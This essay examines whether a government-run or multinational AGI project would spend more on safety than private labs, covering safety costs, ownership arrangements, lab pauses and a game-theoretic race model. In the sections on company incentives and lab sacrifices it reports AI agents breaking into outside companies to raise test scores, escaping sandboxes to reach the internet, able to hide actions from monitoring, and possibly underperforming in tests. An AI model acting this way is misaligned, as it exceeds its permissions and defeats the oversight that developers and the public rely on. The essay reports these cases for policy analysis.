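# Would a government-run or multinational AGI project pay more for safety?

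## The kinds of AGI project and what safety costs them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Private companies do most of the work towards it. Those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs, and they compete for customers, investors and researchers.

Some people would prefer that one state, or several together, build AGI. They argue that a public project has no customers to lose or investors to please, so it could go slowly and check its systems with great care. Their opponents reply that states have rivals too, and that national-security urgency and secrecy might harm safety more than commercial pressure does.

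Definitions of AGI differ in the level of capability they require. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which contains an official proposal for an American AGI programme, defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition combines two thresholds, and the second is much higher. A government that funded a race to AGI would have to decide which one it was paying for, because a more capable system would be both more dangerous and more expensive.

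Supervision is a large part of the cost of safety. People check today's AI systems mostly by looking at their output, which gets harder as the output gets longer or more difficult, as with a proof that only a dozen mathematicians could follow or a day's work by a thousand copies of a programming model. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check for themselves. In one family of methods, a second AI system looks for mistakes in the first system's work, and a person judges the criticism, which is usually easier than judging the work. Nobody yet knows how well such methods will work on systems much more capable than their supervisors.

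### What a developer gives up

A safety cost is whatever a developer gives up to make a system safer. Researchers also call it the alignment tax, where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. The cost comes in several forms, and a developer with plenty of one resource may be short of another.

The most obvious costs of safety are staff and money. On 3 December 2026, US officials met six American companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These salaries and audit fees are probably small compared with the cost of training a model.

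Computing power can cost far more. If a developer has a second model check every answer from the first, and the second model is as large and does as much work, the computing bill for running the system doubles. A smaller checker costs less but will probably miss more.

Delay is harder to offset with money. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how a US government project might organise itself, compared companies' rules on when to test a model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's rule called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 10,000-fold increase, testing at every doubling means thirteen rounds, while testing at every sixfold increase means five. If each round held up training for two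 weeks (an invented figure), the stricter developer would lose 26 weeks and the laxer one ten. The difference of about four months could use up a developer's entire lead over its nearest rival.

Safety measures can also make the product worse. A filter that blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses will also block some microbiologists who have good reasons for asking, and they may switch to a competitor with a looser filter.

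Outside auditors also need close access to a model to test it properly, and each additional person with that access is another route by which trade secrets, or the model itself, could leak. Giving outsiders authority as well as access is a bigger sacrifice. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse the training of each new model. A project under such a board loses some of its freedom of action, and that loss doesn't appear in its budget.

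A project can fairly easily turn money into staff and computing power, but much less easily into time. A government that believed a rival was three months behind could pay for every auditor and checking model anyone has proposed and still refuse to wait four months.

### From regulated companies to a joint project

There are more than two ways to organise an AGI project, though the debate often presents a choice between private labs and a new Manhattan Project (the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs).

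| Arrangement | Who owns the developer | Who makes the main decisions | Rivals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private labs under regulation | Investors | Company managers, within legal limits | Other companies, at home and abroad |
| Soft nationalization | Mostly investors | Managers and officials, with officials gaining ground | Other companies, at home and abroad |
| National project | The government, or contractors working for it | One government | Foreign states and companies; domestic companies too, unless the law stops them |
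| Multinational project | Member governments, or a body they set up | A council of member governments | States outside the project; companies too, unless the members stop them |

Regulation can shift companies' resources toward safety without changing who owns the companies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that if slowing down becomes necessary, the government should define thresholds at which AI systems that automate AI research become severely dangerous. Past a threshold, the government would give companies reasons to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, partly because a government could do it badly.

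Soft nationalization means growing state control of private labs through contracts, orders and rules, without state ownership. It can begin with reporting duties and resident officials, like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants. Later steps include government seats on the board, government approval of large training runs and a say over who runs the company. Regulation may turn into nationalization without any single decision marking the change. People who expect this route point out that buying the labs outright would be ruinously expensive, that some labs are deeply integrated into companies such as Google and Meta, and that shareholders would fight a seizure in court. They also think officials could get most of what they want for national security without seizing the labs.

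A national project puts AGI development under the direct control of one government. The government might not need to take ownership of AI companies to do this. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. By taking most of the available computing power for its own project, a government could in effect prevent frontier training anywhere else in the country. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act would allow this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

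In a multinational project, several governments fund and oversee the work together. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation, are the usual models.

Any of these projects could come with a legal monopoly. A government might license a single private company to train frontier models, or ban everyone except its own project from training them. The members of a joint project could each pass the same ban at home. The monopoly would apply only where the law does, so an American one would shut down OpenAI's competitors in California but not those in Beijing and Hangzhou.

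### Ownership, control and rivals

The case for a public project depends on distinguishing who owns it, who controls it and whether it has rivals.

A government can own part of an AI company and have very little control over it. Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*, relaying an account in the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has suggested giving the federal government a 5% stake. The stake would be worth about $43 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, and the shares could go into a fund that pays dividends to the public. A 5% stake would not let the government decide when a model is safe enough to release.

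Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much stronger measure, S. 4825, under which certain AI companies would transfer half their equity to a public fund, along with voting rights and board seats. That might give the government real control, but it could also give it a commercial motive. The fund would pay out more as the companies grew more valuable, so the officials casting its votes would have a reason to dislike expensive delays. The publisher Steve Forbes raised a related objection, that public ownership would blur the line between the regulator and the regulated.

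A government can also control a company without owning it. The US government let Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel on condition that the government received a "golden share", which gives its holder a veto or other influence over major decisions. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, covers this and several other devices. In 2008, a federal agency took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac while private shareholders kept their shares. A state could in principle use similar means to obtain a veto over dangerous training runs, for far less than it would cost to buy a frontier lab.

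A government that owns or controls a lab still has rivals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, above all China. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and asks how large a lead would be enough, but nobody she spoke to in Washington had a clear answer. The US would face the same problem if it put every American lab under one government department.

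The labels "private" and "public" also fit Chinese AI labs poorly, because a lab can have private founders, state investors and foreign competitors at once. In a study cited by the Congressional Research Service, 71% of Chinese AI firms that had received both government and private venture capital got the government money first, and government investments often entitle the state to a say in decisions. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) describes the release of Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) as a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. The committee is a political body arguing for American countermeasures, so its view of Chinese motives calls for some caution.

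### Able to pay, willing to pay, and spending it well

The case for a public project needs separate evidence that a government would pay for the safety measures it could afford, and that those measures would make the system safer. Supporters often infer the first claim from the government's ability to pay, and the second from the first.

A government AGI project would not necessarily be better able to pay for safety than a private one. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, equivalent to about $100 billion today. The largest American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's estimate, so a public project on the scale of Apollo would have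 had less than a quarter of their budget. It would have the advantage of not needing to earn the money back, but a legislature would have to approve its funding every year.

The Genesis Mission suggests that a government project can be free of investors and still face budget pressure. Genesis is a US Department of Energy-led programme for AI in science, and people compared it to the Manhattan Project when it began. After a year, around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it, but its director, Darío Gil, said that funding still limited it, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress had turned down a White House request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office. Genesis is not presented as an AGI project, and Congress might be more generous to one that it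 saw as a matter of survival.

Governments have some means that companies lack. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that without government help, labs may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. If that is right, protection against such theft is a safety measure that a company can't secure on its own, however much it spends.

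A project's willingness to make sacrifices for safety depends on what the people in charge want. The commissioners who proposed an American AGI programme in 2024 described it as "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" the technology, and neither of the two specific actions they attached concerns safety. This suggests that safety was not their reason for wanting the programme, though it does not prove that the programme would neglect safety. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that any US government project would probably aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries, so she urges its leaders to keep open the option of abandoning that goal if the evidence turns against it. Chessen and Martell, who prefer a public and civilian programme on the Apollo model, list heavy investment in safety and security research among its purposes. The same government could follow either their plan or the commissioners'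 with the same budget.

A project might be willing to pay for safety and still spend the money badly. Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is and which lines of research will matter, so Hastings-Woodhouse would give each research agenda its own team. Some useful measures are cheap. She describes a US system for urgent intelligence warnings, set up in 1959, that within a year cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. An AGI project with a similar channel and a leader prepared to act on its warnings might be safer than a project that had neither but spent ten times as much on safety.

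### The proposal and its standing in December 2026

The most official proposal for a state AGI programme came on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress 32 recommendations. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China. All 12 members supported the recommendations, and the first of the ten priorities was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI.

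The proposal was closer to a very large procurement contract than to the wartime Manhattan Project. Congress would give the executive branch multiyear authority and funding to sign contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give goods in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others. Private firms would still do the work. The commissioners did not call for public ownership or ask Congress to close competing labs.

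A year later, the US-China Commission's priorities had shifted, and a new federal agency for economic statecraft headed its list, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The wider debate over government control of AI continued. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had long thought it might be better for a government to build AGI, though he considered this unlikely on the current course, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for public ownership, arguing that AI is too dangerous to belong to oligarchs. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes such calls, which he considers a familiar reaction to every major new technology.

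Public sources up to early December 2026 yield no example of a government running a frontier AGI project of its own. A secret one would not show up in them, so this is weaker than a finding that none exists. The nearest public candidates fall well short:

- The Genesis Mission is, in the words of the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a "scientific platform". In August 2026 the department added a plan to build open-weight models for scientific research with companies, national laboratories and universities, as the Chinese-language news site Sina reported in Sina's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026).
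- The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026, with the director of national intelligence at its head, is a task force that will consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).
- Britain's £500 million sovereign AI fund invests in private start-ups.

The case for a public project is therefore a prediction about an institution that nobody has yet seen at work. Reduced to its premises, it runs as follows:

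1. Competition makes companies pay less for safety than the risks justify.
2. A public project escapes that competition.
3. The money, computing power and time that the project no longer needs for competing go to safety.

If all three premises hold, a public project would spend more on safety than private companies do. They may also hold only in part. A project that faces foreign competitors but no domestic ones might have more money to spare but no more time, so it could more easily hire auditors than wait for their results. Even if a premise fails, a government might spend more on safety for reasons unrelated to competition, such as the fear of answering to voters after a disaster.

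## Does commercial pressure make companies underpay for safety?

A company underpays for safety, in the sense of the first premise, when it rejects a measure it would accept if it had to pay for all the harm its systems might do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delay of a few weeks would cost a lab $2 billion and cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. The delay is worth $5 billion to society. But a lab can't lose more than it owns. If it owns $100 billion, the delay is worth at most $1 billion to its shareholders, and a lab that considers only their interests will reject it.

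Real labs may be in a similar position. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put Anthropic's expected market value above $1 trillion, so its shareholders could in principle cover a disaster of that size, but not a much larger one. Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing.

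Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about the risks to anyone else, and wants a second prospectus to cover them. Because a share prospectus exists to inform investors, Anthropic had to describe its shareholders' possible losses in far more detail than the public's, so the omission is no sign of indifference.

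### Release dates, customers and investors

Labs can lose business quickly when a rival has a better model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to customers' dislike of several of its models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Even so, revenue grew 45% in three months. At that rate, if a six-week delay set all growth back equally, revenue would be about 16% lower on any given date. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because a lab can keep improving and selling its existing models while it waits.

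Customers also find it hard to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. A firm that buys a coding model can check whether the code runs, but it can't easily check whether the model would break into another company's computers once in 100,000 runs. In September 2026, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google reported that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test the previous May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Customers couldn't have learned either fact by using the products, so two labs that spend very different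 amounts on such problems may look the same to them.

Investors add to the pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Amodei has called for limits on that process.

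Anthropic's investors, however, have less power than most, because the founders hold a special share that lets them largely run the company. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so its main constraint is time rather than money.

A lab that wants to slow down also has to consider what its competitors will do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the game in which two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint safety testing and shared information could reduce the danger of a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut safety to keep up with one another. But labs may avoid such cooperation for fear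 of violating antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

### Commercial reasons to pay for safety

Competition can also push companies to do more for safety, which Amodei calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media.

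Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, because it justifies building frontier models at a company that considers them dangerous. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect exists but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. The recruitment effect probably works best for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can copy cheaply, such as publishing a risk report. Losing a few recruits seems less likely to persuade a company to hold back a profitable model for a year.

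Labs also have a reputational reason to be careful, though competitors share some of the benefit. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If so, a careful lab protects its rivals' reputations as well as its own, and it can still suffer for a rival's carelessness. This gives labs a stronger reason to want safety rules for everyone than to spend more on safety than their competitors do.

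The threat of lawsuits works more directly, and Anthropic lists it among its risks. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI law. He does not think liability is enough by itself. A company cannot pay more than it has, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working court to hear the case.

Customers who need reliable systems will pay for some safety work. A coding agent that deletes a client's database is both dangerous and a bad product, so a lab that trains its agent not to do this will sell more. Labs have much less commercial reason to prevent failures that are very rare, or that might appear only in systems far more capable than today's, and many safety researchers fear those failures most.

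### What the labs have given up

Incidents prompted most of the delays at OpenAI. In July 2026, agents that the company was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to improve their test score. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and in August the company announced a two-week training pause. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

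The September pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

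OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to a voluntary sacrifice. KTVU reports that on 28 September the company halted the new model's rollout after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. But the decision came just over a week after the internet escape, when OpenAI was under close public scrutiny.

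In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause. In July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, it announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, and it later halted some evaluations. So at both companies, some of the largest costs of the summer followed events that managers could hardly have ignored.

The clearest voluntary sacrifice came on 30 November, when Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders (Mathur, *Anthropic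 pushes next AI model to January*). It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Two other measures could slow Anthropic further. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to improve later models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. That pause would cost revenue sooner than a delay in training would.

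Outsiders can't tell how far the six-week pause set Anthropic back, because they don't know its training schedule. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it risked half its lead. But one commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished training other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn, which would mean Anthropic lost less ground to its main rival. A third thought that an employee would expose a fake pause.

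Even with these doubts, the delay counts against the view that companies slow down only after an accident. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares on 19 November and told its new shareholders about the delay 11 days later. Weeks earlier, thezvi had taken Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down on its own.

Yet Anthropic's six-week delay is far shorter than what Amodei thinks would be useful. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. Anthropic could delay again, and Amodei was describing a slowdown by the whole industry. Still, if his estimate is roughly right, the labs are delaying much less than the risks justify.

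Commercial pressure is only part of the reason, because Amodei also worries about authoritarian rivals, as the people running a public project would. The gap between six weeks and two years is therefore good evidence that companies do too little for safety, but weaker evidence that their shareholders and customers are the cause.

Safety spending is harder to judge than delay. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising AI risks, but he does not say how large a fraction. Outsiders can't calculate the share of staff working on safety from the number of employees moved to it, because that number leaves out how many were already there and how many remain on other work. The share of computing power would be an even better measure, since a lab could double its safety staff and still give them too few chips to test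 anything at scale. If a lab published both shares every quarter, outsiders could see whether its safety work was keeping pace with its other work.

Labs have been more reluctant to give outsiders access. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI followed. According to thezvi, the labs have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets.

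### Calls to slow down together

Many people inside the labs think no single company can slow down enough. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Axios reported that Leo Gao, a technical employee at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

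Signing a statement is easy, so it is weaker evidence of a company's willingness to pay for safety than delaying a training run is. It is still useful evidence about commercial pressure, because the employees who signed know their companies' plans and many probably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

In his September essay, Amodei proposes coordination among companies in democratic countries, then between democratic and authoritarian governments. He says some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Felstead (2026) similarly says that antitrust law might prevent an agreed pause. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

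A leading company may also gain if everyone slows down at once. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed coordinated pacing. Amodei says openly that it would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Karpf agrees with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but concludes that the industry should not be trusted to set its own pace.

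### Why some people want the state to build AGI

Similar worries lead some people to conclude that the state should own the developers or do the work itself. Their reasons vary, and few depend on a prediction about safety budgets. Altman said a government project might be better during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when technology executives were discussing the threat of nationalization. The journalist Casey Newton thought that Altman did not want nationalization, at least for the time being. According to Futurism, Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, warned that the government would take over the technology if Silicon Valley destroyed white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Neither executive argued in these remarks that officials would test models more carefully.

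In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies and put them under public ownership, without compensating their present owners. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman considers it nihilistic to keep building a technology while believing this.

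If the state seized the labs without paying for them, it would have no purchase price to earn back, which would remove one commercial motive. But Ackerman's argument is mainly about who should hold such power, and it is incomplete on safety. He also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the "Security State", but a government takeover might well give the security agencies more influence over the labs. He would also need to show that a public owner would control those agencies better than the companies' customers and shareholders control the labs.

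Samuel Hammond's case is more about safety research itself. In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, he argues that companies leave some important experiments undone because nobody would buy the results. They have little reason to train a model larger than they could profitably sell just to learn early what such models can do. They are also not rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that are easier to understand but perform worse. He also considers it too risky for a private company to deliberately train a model to behave badly in order to study how it fails.

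He proposes that government pay for this work and do the most dangerous part in secure data centres cut off from outside networks. Companies would continue low-risk work as before. For medium-risk work, they would disclose their plans in confidence and accept tests and audits. They could do the riskiest training only in the government's facilities, under official oversight. The labs would remain private, but the state would compel them to cooperate.

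Hammond's figures are badly out of date. In 2023 he put the training cost of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at $200 million at most, and thought that several billion dollars would let the government train models well beyond what companies found worthwhile. By late 2026 Anthropic alone had made computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to thezvi. A government would now have to spend far more than Hammond suggested to train larger models than companies do. His argument about unprofitable experiments holds up better, because studying a deliberately misaligned model can be valuable even if the model isn't the largest in the world.

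### Regulation instead of ownership

Regulation could remove much of the same commercial pressure while leaving the labs in private hands. If every lab must pass the same tests before training or releasing a model, none of them loses customers to a rival that skipped the tests. In the hypothetical case at the start of this section, the delay cost the lab $1 billion more than it was worth to shareholders, so the lab would choose to delay if it were sure to be fined more than $1 billion for refusing. Labs that slowed down because the law required it would also have less to fear from antitrust law than labs that agreed among themselves to slow down.

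Amodei's proposed legislation has five parts: risk assessments, independent tests and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of development. Mathur reports that regulators could block internal training as well as commercial releases if they judged the risks unacceptable. In a passage thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". This is a striking admission from the head of a lab, though he also has commercial reasons to prefer regulation to confiscation.

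The main worry about such rules is that companies will shape or evade them. Ackerman attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic under which, he says, regulators could block a model only if it risked killing more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. A lab that helps set the threshold can set it so that its own products pass. According to thezvi, Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law, SB 53, and another that it follows in practice. He doubts that a law could specify risk reports that a determined company couldn't easily game.

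Heavy rules could also protect the largest labs from competition. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Anthropic can afford the staff to comply with complicated requirements, while a ten-person start-up cannot. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest". Both claims could be true, because warnings might frighten customers away and still lead to rules that suit the company. A threshold based on computing power or capability would exempt most small firms, because they don't train frontier models.

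Hammond doubts that regulation can keep up, and compares a reactive approach to driving by the rear-view mirror. Amodei called the policy apparatus "slow and rickety" in June 2026. This slowness is a serious problem for regulation, but the same legislature would have to authorise and fund a national AGI project, a much larger undertaking than a testing requirement.

Regulators can also forbid a lab to train a model before it has passed certain tests, but they would struggle to make the lab do imaginative research it doesn't want to do. The government could instead pay universities, independent institutes or the labs themselves for the experiments Hammond describes. That would fund safety research the market neglects, without the government having to build AGI or own the companies that do.

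## When rivalry between states replaces rivalry between companies

A national project would end competition between the labs it absorbed, but not competition with foreign rivals. The second premise, that a public project escapes competition, can therefore be wholly true only if every serious developer is in one country. A national project might still face less competition than the labs did. If American labs are weeks apart and the best Chinese lab is many months behind, a single American project would have more time to spend on safety than any of the labs had before, as long as China stayed many months behind once the project began.

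### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a lead in an AI race can let a team take more precautions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Raising s therefore increases a team's chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, but reduces its speed by the same amount.

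A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e is the team's enmity towards the rival. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the chaser can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its AI would then work with probability s − d, so overtaking is worth about s − d to it. If the chaser lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the chaser. The chaser therefore undercuts the leader when

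s − d > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can sustain safety of d/e but no more, or complete safety if d/e is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result for the case in which every team knows every other team's capability.

In this model, doubling the lead doubles the safety a leader can sustain, and doubling the enmity halves it. Because the formula has no term for ownership, a government project and a private lab with the same lead and enmity would be equally safe. A state takeover would therefore improve safety only if it lengthened the lead or reduced the enmity.

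The following example uses invented numbers to show how that could happen.

| Situation | Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Safety the leader can sustain | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Companies merge; the nearest rival is now foreign | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The merger also raises enmity | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| The rival merges its own labs and halves the lead | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 85% |

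In the first row, the second company could win by cutting its safety to 0.1, but it would do just as well by letting the leader win (half of the leader's 0.2). If the leader raised its safety to 0.3, the second company would get 0.15 from losing but 0.2 from winning with safety of 0.2, so the leader would have to lower its safety again.

A lead of 0.1 is a tenth of the time complete safety would take. If complete safety took two years, a lead of 0.1 would be about ten weeks and a lead of 0.3 about seven months.

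The merger triples the safety the leader can sustain, but the two reactions to it, higher enmity and a faster foreign rival, together more than cancel the gain. Higher enmity can't cancel it alone, because even at e = 1 a lead of 0.3 supports more safety than the companies managed. At that level of enmity, the merger becomes harmful once the rival has closed more than a third of the gap, whereas if enmity stayed at 0.5, the rival would have to close more than two-thirds. Anyone who argues for a national project on safety grounds therefore needs to estimate how much faster the rival would go in response.

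The merger might also improve safety less than the second row suggests. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but a foreign government may well care more about losing than a domestic competitor does. If the foreign government's enmity was already 1 before the merger, safety would rise only from 0.2 to 0.3.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table uses their formulas for a race in which enmity is at their model's maximum and capabilities can differ by up to twice the speed a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

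| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the front two are likely to be closer together. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams take large risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. This gives some support to a national project, but the formulas don't account for a real merger also pooling the labs' chips and staff.

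More surprisingly, information can reduce safety in the model. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its safety, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting would change the result. A government would probably still want to know its lead. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that any strategy that relies on a lead requires measuring it accurately. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI. They add that measurement is difficult because a developer can make its AI underperform in tests, and nobody knows how to establish the upper limit of an AI's abilities. Ignorance might be less safe in practice than in the model, since a government that doesn't know its lead may assume a rival is close behind.

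### What the model leaves out

In the model, a project can become safer only by slowing down. The formula therefore leaves out safety measures that a government could buy without slowing down, such as more auditors or more computing power for checking models.

Every team in the model also knows how dangerous its choices are. Real officials may think the risk of disaster is close to zero, in which case they would cut safety even with a long lead. The model's teams settle immediately on their final choices, with no chance to learn from a small accident or reach an agreement. In *AI arms race*, a thread about the model on the web forum LessWrong, readers suggested adding a government regulator. They also pointed out that an AI system may have to be safe in some respects before it is useful in the real world, so safety and speed aren't always opposed.

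How much safety a lead allows also depends on how long complete safety would take. A seven-month lead covers 0.3 of the work if it takes two years, but only 0.03 if it takes twenty. At 0.03, the leader can sustain almost no safety at any level of enmity a rival state is likely to have. Barnett and Scher think the necessary understanding could take decades of research, which helps explain why they expect a national lead to provide so little safety. Someone who thinks alignment needs a few careful months should be much more interested in a national lead.

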